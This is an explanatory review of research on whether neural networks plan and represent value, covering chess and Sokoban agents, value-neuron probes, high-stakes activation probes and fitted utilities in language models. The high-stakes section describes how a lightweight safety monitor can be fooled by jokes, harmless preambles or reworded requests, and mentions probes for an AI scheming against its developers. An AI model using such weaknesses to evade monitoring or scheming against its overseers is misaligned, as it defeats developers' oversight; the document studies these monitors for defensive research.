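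The DeepMind networks also show that the computation for planning can be done before play. Stockfish did thousands of days of searching before the network played a game, and the network then played each move in milliseconds. This suits chess, where the rules and the value of a win stay the same. If either changed, somebody would have to run Stockfish again under the new conditions and retrain the network.

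### Predicting the next few moves

*Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes DiffuSearch, a chess network trained to look ahead on its own. It is a diffusion model, which starts with random content and refines it over several passes, as image generators do with pictures. In 20 passes, DiffuSearch fills in the next four moves, counting both players', and the three positions between them. Every part of the sequence can affect every other part in each pass, so a bad position three moves later can change the first move. The training examples came from Stockfish, which played the moves it rated best for both sides.

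They compared DiffuSearch with networks of the same type that they had trained on the same games.

| Method | Elo after 10,000 training games | Elo after 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy Stockfish's move | 1075 | 1467 |
| Predict the value of each move | 1294 | 1521 |
| Tree search with 100 simulations | 1186 | 1469 |
| DiffuSearch | 1728 | 1995 |

DiffuSearch beat the tree search by more than 500 points and needed only 20 passes, though each pass covers four positions instead of one. But the tree search was weak. With 100,000 training games it was only 2 points better than copying moves, whereas search adds hundreds of points to AlphaZero. Poor value estimates are the likely reason, since a network that played from those estimates alone rated only 1078. The experiment therefore shows that a network can do better by predicting the future than by searching with poor value estimates, but not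 that prediction can replace a good search.

Ye and colleagues also varied what DiffuSearch had to predict, and counted how often its first move matched Stockfish's. A network that only copied moves matched 22% of the time. DiffuSearch matched 15% of the time when it predicted future moves without the positions they led to, but 41% when it predicted both. Adding an estimate of each future's value made no further difference. An ordinary transformer that predicted the same moves and positions in order, starting with the first move, matched 27% of the time.

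Performance therefore improved when models represented consequences, but not when they represented values explicitly. However, Stockfish had used its own values to choose the training moves, so explicit values may have added little for a model that had already learned to predict good moves.

### A plan inside a Sokoban agent

DiffuSearch learned which futures to predict from Stockfish's examples, but the agent that Bush and colleagues studied had no such examples. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes four boxes onto four targets around the walls of an 8 × 8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push may trap a box in a corner and make the level impossible to solve.

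The agent is a DRC, a type that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three layers with memory and runs three rounds of internal computation, called ticks, before each move. It has no search routine or separate world model. After 250 million moves of trial and error, it solved 97.3% of levels it had never seen. According to Bush and colleagues, agents of this type do better at Sokoban than MuZero, which has a planner.

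An agent may play well without planning, by relying on a large collection of learned rules of thumb. A theorem shows that general agents contain world models, but an agent may have such a model without using it to plan. Bush and colleagues therefore looked inside the network for plans, and for evidence that it evaluated them and used them to choose its moves.

They began with two facts about each square of the grid:

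- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, if it ever does
- the direction in which it will next push a box off the square, if it ever does

These facts depend on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers let it finish each level and then trained probes to predict them from its network's earlier activity. Some probes used only the 32 numbers that a layer stores for the relevant square. Probes that also used the neighbouring squares scored between 0.92 and 0.94 for the four push directions, where 1 means no misses or false alarms. The same kind of probe scored only about 0.4 when it used the picture of the board instead. The network had therefore already computed much of what the agent was going to do.

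Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stored a list of future actions, such as left, left, up. Probes predicting the agent's action one to ten moves ahead were only slightly more accurate when given the network's activity than when given the board. The agent seems to represent its plan more as a route across the board than as a list of actions.

The decoded directions usually joined up into paths from boxes to targets. From one tick to the next, the paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In one level, the agent first marked an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. In another, it reassigned a box to a different target. These revisions suggest that it was evaluating its plans, but they are selected examples. A test on 1,000 levels gives broader evidence that plans improve with time. The researchers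 made the agent stand still for the first five moves, which gave it 15 extra ticks. As the ticks passed, the decoded plans became better predictions of what it later did.

### Changing the plan

Bush and colleagues altered these plans to test whether the agent used them. They built levels with a short route and a long route, where the agent normally took the short one. They added the pattern for "never" to the network's activity at squares on the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route.

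| What the researchers redirected | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Random patterns, across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% | 28–34% |
| The path of a box | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 4–31% |

The plans therefore affect behaviour in the way their content predicts. The same method can also improve the agent's play. In another set of 200 levels, a box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target brings an immediate reward but blocks the corridor. The agent failed all 200 levels when it started immediately, but solved the vast majority when the researchers made it wait first. It could also solve many of them without waiting if the researchers inserted part of the correct plan, such as a step into the corridor.

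The agent could have chosen to wait, because standing still is one of its five possible actions. It receives 1 for each box it pushes onto a target, 10 more for completing the level and −0.01 for every move, and training discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.97 per move. Waiting five moves reduces the value of everything that follows to about 86%. On an ordinary level, waiting would lower the agent's expected reward, because it already solves 97% of these levels. In the corridor levels, where waiting turns almost certain failure into likely success, it should raise the expected reward. The agent still started too soon. It had learned to plan, but in these unusual levels it didn't adjust its planning time to the value of further computation.

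The benefit of extra time varies with the agent's design. With five forced waits, an agent with nine layers and one tick per move solved another 5.3% of a set of medium-difficulty levels, while an agent with one layer and nine ticks solved another 0.8%. Bush and colleagues also found early signs of planning in a network without memory and in an agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man. They say it is unknown whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

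### Future moves in a chess network

The Sokoban agent can improve its plan from one move to the next, but Leela's network, when it plays without search, processes a position only once before producing its output. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examined whether the network still takes future moves into account. The network has 15 layers and keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could study what it stores about a square that matters later.

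The researchers chose 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but that are hard for a much smaller one. In one of them, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn must take it, then checkmates with a rook. The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so the knight's move is the first, the pawn's capture is the second and the rook's move is the third.

For each puzzle, the researchers made a second position by changing one piece so that the original first move was no longer good. They then ran the network on the original puzzle but replaced its activity for one square, in one layer, with the activity from the altered position. If the network then gave the right move a much lower probability, that square must have held information the network needed.

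The square where the third move would land was unusually important. Replacing its activity in the tenth layer reduced the odds of the correct first move enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. For each puzzle, the researchers also picked out the most important of the 61 squares other than the changed square and the landing squares of the first and third moves. Replacing the activity there would lower 50% only to about 37%. The landing square of the opponent's reply showed no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues don't know why, but the reply may be obvious in most of these puzzles.

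They also found part of the route by which this information reaches the first move. Transformers contain attention heads, which pass information from one square to another, and one head in the twelfth layer often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting that single connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million, lowered the probability of the right move by enough to turn 50% into 18% or less. Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces. When the researchers stopped those heads from passing on information about a piece's moves from its future square, the probability of the right move fell by at least as much in 60% of the puzzles they tested. A probe could also identify the square of the third move 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

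These puzzles are atypical chess positions. In 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest. Jenner and colleagues also studied only one line of play per puzzle, so they couldn't tell whether the network compares alternatives.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work to longer puzzles. Probes could still detect the squares of the fifth and seventh moves, but less accurately for moves further ahead. The seventh move, the player's own fourth, seems close to the limit. Replacing the activity on the fifth move's square made the correct first move less likely in most types of puzzle. The effect was strong when the third and fourth moves landed on one square and the fifth on another,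 but almost absent when the fourth and fifth landed on the same square.

Cruz also examined 609 puzzles in which the network was almost evenly divided between two good lines of play. Disrupting the third move's square in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. This suggests that it weighs at least two futures against each other. But different heads mattered in different types of puzzle, and some mattered more when checkmate was near. Cruz accepts that the results can't establish whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns. A pattern that links a sacrifice to a rook's future square could produce many of the same effects.

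### What training supplied

Leela's network does not search in these experiments, but Jenner and colleagues explain that its training data came from searches by an earlier version of Leela. It may have learned to represent future moves because that helped it copy a planner. The Sokoban agent had no planner to copy, so it is better evidence that planning can develop from reward alone.

Both networks were also trained with a value output, which shares a body with the policy output. In the Sokoban agent, the value output estimates the total reward to come, and training uses the estimate to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. After training, the agent takes the action that its policy rates highest, so removing the value output then wouldn't change any of its moves. But learning to predict value has already shaped the part of the network where Bush and colleagues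 found the plans.

| System | Searches a tree when it chooses | Has a value output | Where it learned what is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Yes | Yes | Results of games against itself |
| DeepMind's chess transformer | No | Yes | Stockfish's estimates |
| DiffuSearch, standard version | No | No | Stockfish's choice of moves |
| Sokoban agent | No | Yes | Rewards set by its designers |
| Leela's network without search | No | Yes | Games and searches by an earlier Leela |

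The Sokoban and Leela studies therefore show that planning can arise in a network without a built-in planner. They don't show that a network can learn to estimate value without being trained to, because the designers had trained both networks to do so. DiffuSearch has no value output, but it learned by imitating a program that chooses by value. A better test would be to train a Sokoban agent without a value output, which some reinforcement learning methods allow, and look for an estimate of value inside it. Researchers who find neurons that track value in language models also need to check how much the training contributed to that.

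These experiments also don't show that a network uses estimates of value to choose. Bush and colleagues changed where the agent planned to go, and Jenner and colleagues disrupted information about a future move. Neither group changed the network's estimate of how good a route or position was to see whether its choice would change.

The worth of each outcome also stayed the same throughout. This is usual, and Zhu notes that designing a suitable reward is itself an engineering problem. In chess, however, the worth of a draw can change. Suppose a player must win the last game of a tournament, so a draw is as bad as a loss, and must choose between two moves.

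| Move | Win | Draw | Loss | Expected utility, draw worth 0 | Expected utility, draw worth −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Risky | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.2 |

Leela's value output gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, so changing only the value assigned to a draw could make a program that uses them switch to the risky move. The probabilities would be slightly wrong, because they come from games in which a draw was worth something to both players. A program that used only the policy would keep playing the quiet move.

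The Sokoban agent would have the same difficulty if its designers made one of the four targets a trap. That target would look the same to the agent as the others, so it would plan a route there as competently as before. To repeat the salt experiment with such an agent, researchers would have to show it what each target is currently worth, then test it by giving a target a value it never had in training.

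## What language models represent about value and stakes

A language model is a network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and predicting again. Unlike the Sokoban agent, it normally has no value output. Developers often train models further with rewards, such as rewards for correct answers to maths problems, but the finished model still outputs only probabilities for the next token.

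Researchers have found signals inside language models that predict whether an answer will be right, whether a conversation could lead to serious harm, and which move an agent should make. It is much less clear that the models use these signals when making choices.

### Training a probe

As a model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the activations contain information about the model's chance of answering a question correctly. The researcher records them at the end of many questions, lets the model answer, and marks each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A probe then learns to predict the marks. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

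p = σ(w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ + b),

where h₁ to hₙ are the activations, the weights w and the constant b are learned, and σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any sum into a probability. With activations of 2, −1 and 0.5, weights of 0.8, 0.3 and −0.4, and b = 0, the sum is 1.1 and the probability is 0.75. The researcher then tests the probe on questions that it did not see in training.

A probe can succeed even if the model hasn't estimated anything. Long questions tend to be hard, so a probe might do well just by detecting length. A large probe might also compute the estimate itself. With enough training, such a probe could learn to pick good chess moves from a photograph of the board, though nothing in the photograph evaluates moves. One safeguard is to train a second probe on the input alone for comparison, as Bush and colleagues did with the picture of the Sokoban board.

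Even a probe that passes this test shows only that value can be decoded from the model's activations. To test whether the model uses that information, researchers can set activations to zero, patch in activations from another text, or steer the model by adding a fixed pattern to its activations. A general loss of performance isn't enough evidence that it does. Disconnecting a car's battery, for example, disables both the fuel gauge and the starter motor, even though the starter doesn't rely on the gauge.

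### Predicting whether an answer will be right

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained probes to estimate a model's chance of success as it works on a problem. Like a caching agent, each probe learns from prediction errors, and the final result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

To find out how many activations the probe needs, Xu and colleagues ranked its inputs by the total size of their weights and removed the lowest-ranked ones. The probe predicted about as well with 1% of its inputs as with all of them. The researchers call the remaining inputs "value neurons", where a neuron is one position in a layer's list of activations.

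They tested the predictions before the model started writing its answer. Their measure, the AUC, is the chance that a question the model will get right scores higher than one it will get wrong, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows averages over four small models and two sets of questions.

| Basis for the prediction | AUC |
|---|---|
| Value neurons | 0.67 |
| Length of the question | 0.62 |
| Linear probe on all the neurons | 0.60 |
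| The model's own stated confidence | 0.52 |
| Probability of the first token of the answer | 0.48 |

The value neurons did best on average, though not by much, and their result is for whichever number of neurons worked best. For the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, question length alone did better than the value neurons on both sets of questions. The signal gets stronger as the model works, and at the end of a finished answer the AUC is mostly above 0.8.

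A few neurons are enough, but the other 99% may also carry the information. In a room with ten thermometers, a probe for temperature needs only one, and which one it picks may be an accident. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) found this problem in a similar claim about neurons that predict when a model will make things up. The neurons did predict it, and silencing them affected the model's accuracy more than silencing random ones. But the selection method had drawn representatives from larger groups of correlated neurons, and no neuron was selected for all three sets of questions. The same thing could have happened with value neurons, though the study didn't test them and Xu and colleagues select them somewhat differently.

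Value neurons recur more often than chance would predict. Xu and colleagues compared Qwen-2.5-7B with a version of it that had been rewarded for correct answers. About 44% of the top 1% of neurons in each model were also in the other model's top 1%. This is an overlap score of 0.283, compared with 0.005 for random selections. The model therefore seems to have acquired much of this signal before it was rewarded for correct answers. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) had earlier reported, in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, that Llama 3 70B learned from prediction errors as it worked on tasks described in its prompt.

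Xu and colleagues decode expected success on a task, not a general utility. If a model has a 70% chance of answering a quiz question correctly and a 70% chance of giving the right dose of a drug, the ideal value probe returns 0.7 for both. Success always counts as 1 and failure as 0, so the stakes are 1 for every question, as they were in the button test. Predicting success also doesn't require a preference for it, just as a bookmaker can estimate a horse's chances without caring whether it wins.

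Xu and colleagues suggest that developers might still use the estimate to decide how much computation to spend on each question. But developers would also need to know how likely more computation is to improve the answer.

### Silencing the value neurons

The researchers tested whether the neurons matter by setting the top 1% to zero in one layer at a time while a version of Qwen-2.5-7B solved maths problems. With no neurons silenced, the model solved 75.2% of the problems. They compared the results with those from silencing random neurons and from silencing the neurons rated most important by Wanda, a standard method for deciding which parts of a network can be removed.

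| Layer silenced | Value neurons | Random neurons | Wanda's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 73.4% |
| Mean | 20.3% | 74.6% | 65.8% |

Silencing neurons chosen by a probe that predicts the next token, rather than success, did no harm, and mean accuracy was 76.4%. So the damage doesn't come simply from removing neurons that a probe relies on.

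Xu and colleagues then checked whether silencing value neurons harms everything the model does. They silenced the value neurons in layer 2 and gave the model three sets of reasoning problems and two sets of questions that only require recalling a fact.

| Set of questions | Type | Normal accuracy | Value neurons silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Reasoning | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 93.0% | 52.8% |
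| ARC | Reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | 27.2% | 24.2% |

The model can therefore still retrieve facts, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign that the neurons may be specifically related to reward. But reasoning answers are also much longer than factual ones, and small errors add up. If silencing the neurons caused one fatal error every 500 tokens on average, a 500-token solution would avoid one 37% of the time and a five-token answer 99% of the time. The neurons could then be important for writing any long, connected text, whether or not they represent value. The factual recall test also used the layer where silencing did the least harm to maths. In layer 5, where maths accuracy fell to 1.2%, factual recall might have suffered too.

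Xu and colleagues describe their interventions as preliminary, not as conclusive causal evidence. They don't know whether a probe trained on a different sample of the model's answers would select the same neurons. The selected neurons may also overlap with ones that have unusually large activations, which could affect the network's performance for other reasons. Silencing several known kinds of unusually large or influential activations did much less damage, lowering accuracy on MATH500 to 65.8% at worst, but the researchers still consider the possible overlap an open question. They thank Nell Watson for a preregistered independent replication but don't give its results.

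Silencing is a poor way to show that a model uses value, because the resulting drop in accuracy has many other possible explanations. Steering the model's estimate of its chance of success would be a better test. If the model uses that estimate to decide whether to continue a line of reasoning, raising it should make the model persist with a bad approach, and lowering it should make the model abandon a good one. Xu and colleagues name this kind of steering as a natural next step.

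An external search can use information in a language model's activations to improve its solutions. In one study, researchers estimated how much each paragraph of a solution changed the chance of success by having the model finish the solution several times from before and after the paragraph. If it succeeded in 30% of attempts before and 80% after, the paragraph was worth +0.5. They trained a probe to predict these changes from the activations, then had the model write four versions of each paragraph and kept the one the probe scored highest. Average accuracy on MATH500 across three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when they kept a version at random. The improvement came from a search that the researchers had added, so the models had evidently not made full use of the information in their activations on their own.

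### Steering towards good and bad

A project at New York University came closer to the missing test. *How's it going*, a summary by one of its authors, describes training language models to move through emoji mazes. Moving onto a ruler earned a reward, moving onto a card index brought a punishment, and a receipt was neutral. The researchers chose emoji that didn't differ in their emotional associations, and got the same effects when they swapped which one they rewarded.

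They then compared the model's average activations for moves onto rulers with those for other moves to find a direction for reward, and found a direction for punishment in the same way. The two directions were roughly opposite. The line between them also separated pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones, although the mazes contained nothing emotional. Activations moved towards the reward end when the model answered maths and general-knowledge questions correctly, even among answers given with similar confidence.

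Adding these directions to a model's activations changed the tone of its replies, how often it backtracked in its reasoning, how confident it was and how often it refused requests. The same directions worked in a model that had not been trained on the mazes, so training seems to have attached the rewards to a distinction between good and bad that the model had already learned from text. The researchers call this good-bad axis functional welfare, meaning how well things are going for the system's goals, and make no claim about experience.

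This is better evidence of a causal role than silencing provides, because the model changes its behaviour in recognisable ways instead of breaking down. But a gloomier tone or an extra check is a general change in behaviour, and doesn't show that the model uses the signal to choose between options. To show that, a researcher would have to raise the value of one option alone and see whether the model picked it. When a reader asked whether the direction tracks the total reward of a whole run through the maze, the author said he didn't know. He also doubted that the trained models liked the rewarded emoji outside the maze. Another reader argued that such experiments show how easily researchers can steer a system until it satisfies their chosen measure of welfare.

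### Detecting high stakes

A model that knew its chance of success would still need to know how much depended on succeeding. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) looked for a signal of such stakes in a model's activations. They call an interaction high-stakes if the context indicates that a model's actions or outputs could have substantial real-world consequences, as when somebody asks a chatbot for medical or investment advice. They mean consequences for people, so stakes in this sense are not the model's own utility.

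The researchers needed thousands of labelled examples and used another model, GPT-4o, to write them. When they asked only for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, GPT-4o relied too much on particular words, so they had it invent situations first and then write messages about them in different tones, lengths and languages. In one low-stakes message, the writer talks of starving and agony because friends can't decide where to have dinner. GPT-4o also scored every message for stakes from 1 to 10. The researchers removed messages that scored from 4 to 7, those whose scores were uncertain, and those that a simple word-counting program could classify too easily.

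The probe was trained on activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. The preferred design gives each token a score for how strongly it suggests high stakes and a weight for how much that score should count, then takes the weighted average of the scores. Both words in "launder money", for example, get a high score and a high weight. Probes that used every token did better than one that used only the last token.

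McKenzie and colleagues tested the probes on six other collections of text, including medical notes, messages about mental health and attempts to get harmful answers from chatbots. The average AUC was above 0.91, similar to that of medium-sized language models prompted or trained to do the same task. The probes need about a millionth of the computation that those models do, because Llama has to produce the activations anyway to reply.

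The probe is much weaker when false alarms have to be rare. If it is allowed to wrongly flag only 1% of low-stakes messages, it detects 43% of the high-stakes ones, while the best language model detects 55%. Half the test messages were high-stakes, far more than most services would see. If a service handled 10,000 messages and 100 were high-stakes, the probe would flag 43 of those and miss 57. It would also flag 99 low-stakes messages, so about 70% of its alarms would be false.

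The researchers recommend using the probe as a first filter. Messages with scores near the median, which are the hardest to classify, go to a larger model. With one trained model as the second stage, sending it 40% of messages worked as well as sending it all of them. This fixed rule directs extra computation to messages where it may change the answer. The rule is part of a monitor outside Llama, and Llama itself doesn't process a message for longer when the probe flags it.

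### Consequences or wording

The working definition of stakes requires comparing what would happen under each option. A probe trained on GPT-4o's labels might instead detect serious topics or alarming words. McKenzie and colleagues wrote about 100 difficult messages by hand to look for such weaknesses, and found several. The probe flagged a message from someone who had collected a food delivery through the emergency exit doors, but not the same message without the word "emergency". Jokes could lower the score of a dangerous request. So could placing it after a harmless one, for example by asking for a three-day itinerary for Barcelona and then for instructions on harassing people in the street. The probe also misclassified requests for "responsible money laundering". Words such as "minor" sometimes lowered the score even when the situation was serious.

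However, wording can't be the whole explanation. Each test collection contained equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes messages, so a probe that only recognised medical topics would have failed on the medical collections. Small language models with 1 billion parameters, trained on the same examples, did worse than the probe even though they had the full text. Llama's activations therefore seem to contain information about seriousness that takes a fair amount of computation to extract from the words.

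Language models may still not represent consequences. For example, one doctor might ask which of two doses to give a patient, when one would be fatal, and another might ask how to word a letter about a patient who died of an overdose last year. The two messages share almost the same vocabulary and are equally grave, but the choice in the first has far greater consequences. A stricter test would use many such pairs, matched for topic and tone. It could also include pairs where the probability of harm is the same but its size differs, such as a lost parcel and a death. The researchers trained the probe to separate two classes and removed the cases in between, so there is little reason to expect its score to grow in proportion to the possible loss.

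A further limitation is that GPT-4o labelled both the training and test messages, so the AUC measures how well the probe reproduces GPT-4o's judgement. People who labelled some of the messages largely agreed with GPT-4o, sometimes more than they agreed with one another. This supports the labels, but it also shows that "high-stakes" is a vague category even for people.

The experiments don't test whether Llama uses the signal. McKenzie and colleagues wanted a monitor that takes little compute, and such a monitor works equally well whether or not the model uses the signal. A researcher could test this by adding the high-stakes direction to the activations while the model answers a trivial question, and checking whether it becomes more careful, asks for more information or thinks for longer. The effect would also have to differ from that of adding a direction for, say, medicine or fear. McKenzie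 and colleagues propose a different extension, probes for situations that are high-stakes for the AI system itself, such as when it might be scheming against its developers.

### Beliefs and values in a grid world

In conversations, nobody knows the right action or the true value of each outcome, so it is hard to say whether a model acts on what it represents. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this question in a small world where both are known. A language model, gpt-oss-20b, moved through a 9 × 9 grid drawn in text characters to collect a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal. At every step it saw the whole grid, wrote out its reasoning and chose left, right, up or down. The researchers analysed 3,194 of these decisions.

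Three probes estimated the model's beliefs by predicting where the agent was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Before the model had reasoned, the probes were always right about the key and the door in situations outside their training data. They predicted the agent's exact square only 35% of the time, but were within one square of it 96% of the time.

To estimate values, the researchers applied inverse reinforcement learning to the model's own moves. This produced fitted utilities, although the researchers calculated them from activations. The utilities didn't fit very well, predicting 29.2% of new moves made without reasoning and 45.2% of moves made after reasoning. Guessing among four moves would give 25%.

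Okcu and colleagues then measured how well each move matched the estimated beliefs and values. For example, suppose a probe shows that the delivery robot gives a dry underpass a probability of 0.9, and that its fitted utilities are 8 for the safe route, 10 for the short route if the underpass is dry, and −40 for the short route if it is not. The short route then has an expected utility of 5, so if the robot takes it instead of the safe route, the belief-action gap is 3. If the robot knew the state of the underpass before choosing, its expected utility would be 9.8. The difference of 1.8 between this and the safe route's utility is the value of perfect information, which is a loss due to uncertainty rather than inconsistency. The total shortfall is the sum of the gap and this loss, or 4.8.

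For the language model, the researchers compared moves that they forced it to make immediately with moves it made after reasoning.

| Average over all decisions | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total shortfall | 0.681 | 0.582 |

The gap fell by more than two-fifths, but the beliefs the probes detected did not become more accurate. After the model reasoned, the probes identified the exact square only 13% of the time, and their accuracy on the key and the door fell to about 89%. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning brought the model's actions closer to its beliefs and values without making its representation of the grid more accurate. However, they used activations from the last few tokens of the reasoning. By then, the model may have had less need to encode its position in them,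 since the grid was still available in the text.

The fall in the gap also calls for caution, because the researchers fitted separate values to the moves made without reasoning and the moves made after it. A better match might mean that the model followed its values more closely, or that the new values described it better. The second possibility is serious when the earlier values predicted moves only slightly better than guessing. The gap fell under every setting the researchers tried for how strictly a move should follow the values, but those checks still used separately fitted values.

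Other results support the idea that models fail to act on information they have. In three decisions where the agent walked into a wall, the model correctly answered that the way was blocked when asked separately. Okcu and colleagues also trained the value readout on the best moves instead of the model's own moves. Accuracy on new cases rose from 45.4% to 96.0%, so the activations were enough to identify the best move almost every time. However, the readout may have learned the best routes from these labels, using little more than the agent's position.

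### Editing the reasoning and editing the activations

To follow how a decision forms, the researchers also interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose at once. Its preferred move changed six times on average, then settled about halfway through, usually long before the model stated a decision. These changes rarely came from correcting a mistake about the grid. The model answered six questions about its surroundings at each point, and only 14 of the 682 changes coincided with an answer becoming right or wrong.

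Changing the reasoning had a large effect. Okcu and colleagues took the grid from one decision and attached reasoning from another decision that had led to a different move. On average, the model gave the move that matched the borrowed reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move it had originally made for that grid only 0.13 to 0.17. Adding a single sentence stating that the model's second choice was the correct move made the model switch in every case where it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 0.95. Adding a neutral sentence changed the preferred move in about 10% of cases.

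Editing activations had far less effect. The edits targeted the last 12 tokens of the reasoning, where a probe could estimate how close the model was to a firm decision.

| Edit | Model switched to the intended move |
|---|---|
| Add a direction associated with that move | 3.6% |
| Add a random direction of the same size | 3.6% |
| Replace a few dimensions with those from another decision | 0% |
| Replace all the activations in one layer, best layer tested | 20.8% |

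In the Sokoban agent, by contrast, similar edits redirected the agent's path more than 90% of the time. The difference may arise partly because a language model can look back at its earlier text. Editing the last 12 tokens in one layer leaves in place hundreds of tokens of reasoning that support the original move, whereas borrowed reasoning replaces them. Okcu and colleagues also note that they knew of no direction that controls this model's moves, so they couldn't check their method against one. Their result therefore doesn't show that the model ignores the information in these activations.

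The edits also targeted a particular move, not an estimate of value. They were made at a place in the network chosen because it showed how settled the model's choice was. A model could compare the values of squares elsewhere in the network and still pass all these tests.

The effect of the text is also hard to interpret as evidence that the model weighs values. The added sentence stated without a reason that a move was correct, and the model usually made that move even though the full grid it was given contradicted the claim. A sentence that changed only the value of an outcome, such as one stating that a particular square would destroy the agent, would be more informative. If the model then avoided that square, but took a greater risk of entering it when the stated damage was smaller, its written reasoning would serve some of the functions of a utility model, in a form that people can read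 and correct.

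## Whether language models act on fitted utilities and on stakes

Researchers can also study a language model's values without looking at its activations, by repeatedly asking it which of two outcomes it prefers and fitting utilities to its answers. It is harder to tell whether those utilities predict anything the model does besides answering similar questions. Stakes raise a similar problem, because a model may correctly describe a mistake as serious and still act as if it weren't.

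### From paired choices to a utility scale

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid hitting the Earth. They showed pairs of outcomes to 23 language models, asked each model which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to reply only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the options, because a model without a clear preference often picks the same letter whichever outcome it stands for.

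This gives a frequency for each pair, such as choosing the kayak over a horse 84% of the time. To turn frequencies into utilities, Mazeika and colleagues assume that an outcome's utility varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ converts a number into a probability, so that Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is 0.84. If the kayak averages 1.0, the horse averages 0.4 and each has a variance of 0.18, the formula gives 0.6 ÷ 0.6 = 1, which matches the 84%. A computer adjusts the averages and variances of all 500 outcomes until the predicted frequencies are as close as possible to the observed ones.

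The fitted scale derives the distances between outcomes from how often the model chooses one over another, whereas von Neumann's scale derives them from choices between gambles. A model that always chooses $11 over $10 and $1,000 over $10 has a frequency of 100% for both pairs, though the second difference is far larger. Comparisons with other outcomes can help to place the three sums, but the distances still depend on the assumption about random variation in the model's choices.

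Fitted utilities predicted choices not used in the fitting more accurately for larger models. Larger models' preferences were also more consistent. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of options produced a cycle, in which the model preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A, compared with the 25% expected from random answers.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models are more decisive, which they interpret as a sign that the models' preferences are becoming complete. But the question doesn't let a model decline to compare two outcomes. If a model answers "A" whichever outcome is listed first, averaging over both orders gives a 50–50 split, which they treat as indifference. They show that this makes the utilities fit much better, but it doesn't distinguish a model that is indifferent from one that can't compare the outcomes, since both could always answer "A".

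### Valuing a lottery

The distances between utilities matter when a choice involves risk, so Mazeika and colleagues tested them with lotteries. They had models compare a lottery, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, with other outcomes, and used those comparisons to fit a utility for the lottery. They then compared this utility with the average of the prizes' utilities. If $100 has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of −1, the lottery should have a utility of 0.

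The average error fell as models became more capable, including when the models had to supply the probabilities themselves. For example, a capable model's utility for a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of its utilities for individual Democratic candidates winning, weighted by their chances.

This is the best evidence in the study that the distances between fitted utilities are meaningful, since the fitting doesn't force a lottery's utility to equal the average of its prizes' utilities. But an even lottery is an easy test, because a model that placed every gamble about halfway between its best and worst prizes, regardless of the probabilities, would pass. A harder test would lower the chance of the good prize in small steps and check that the lottery's utility fell in proportion.

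A model can dislike risk and still follow this rule. Buchanan and Foster (2026), cited in *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), found that every model they tested avoided risk in economic settings, but to very different degrees. *AI Revealed Preferences* treats this as a sign that models act differently even where their stated preferences look alike.

### How far the scale shifts

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether superficial changes to the prompts altered their fitted utilities. They translated the questions into seven languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and put long software logs before the question. The utilities stayed highly correlated throughout. Later critics made changes that should matter, or that come closer to how people use the models.

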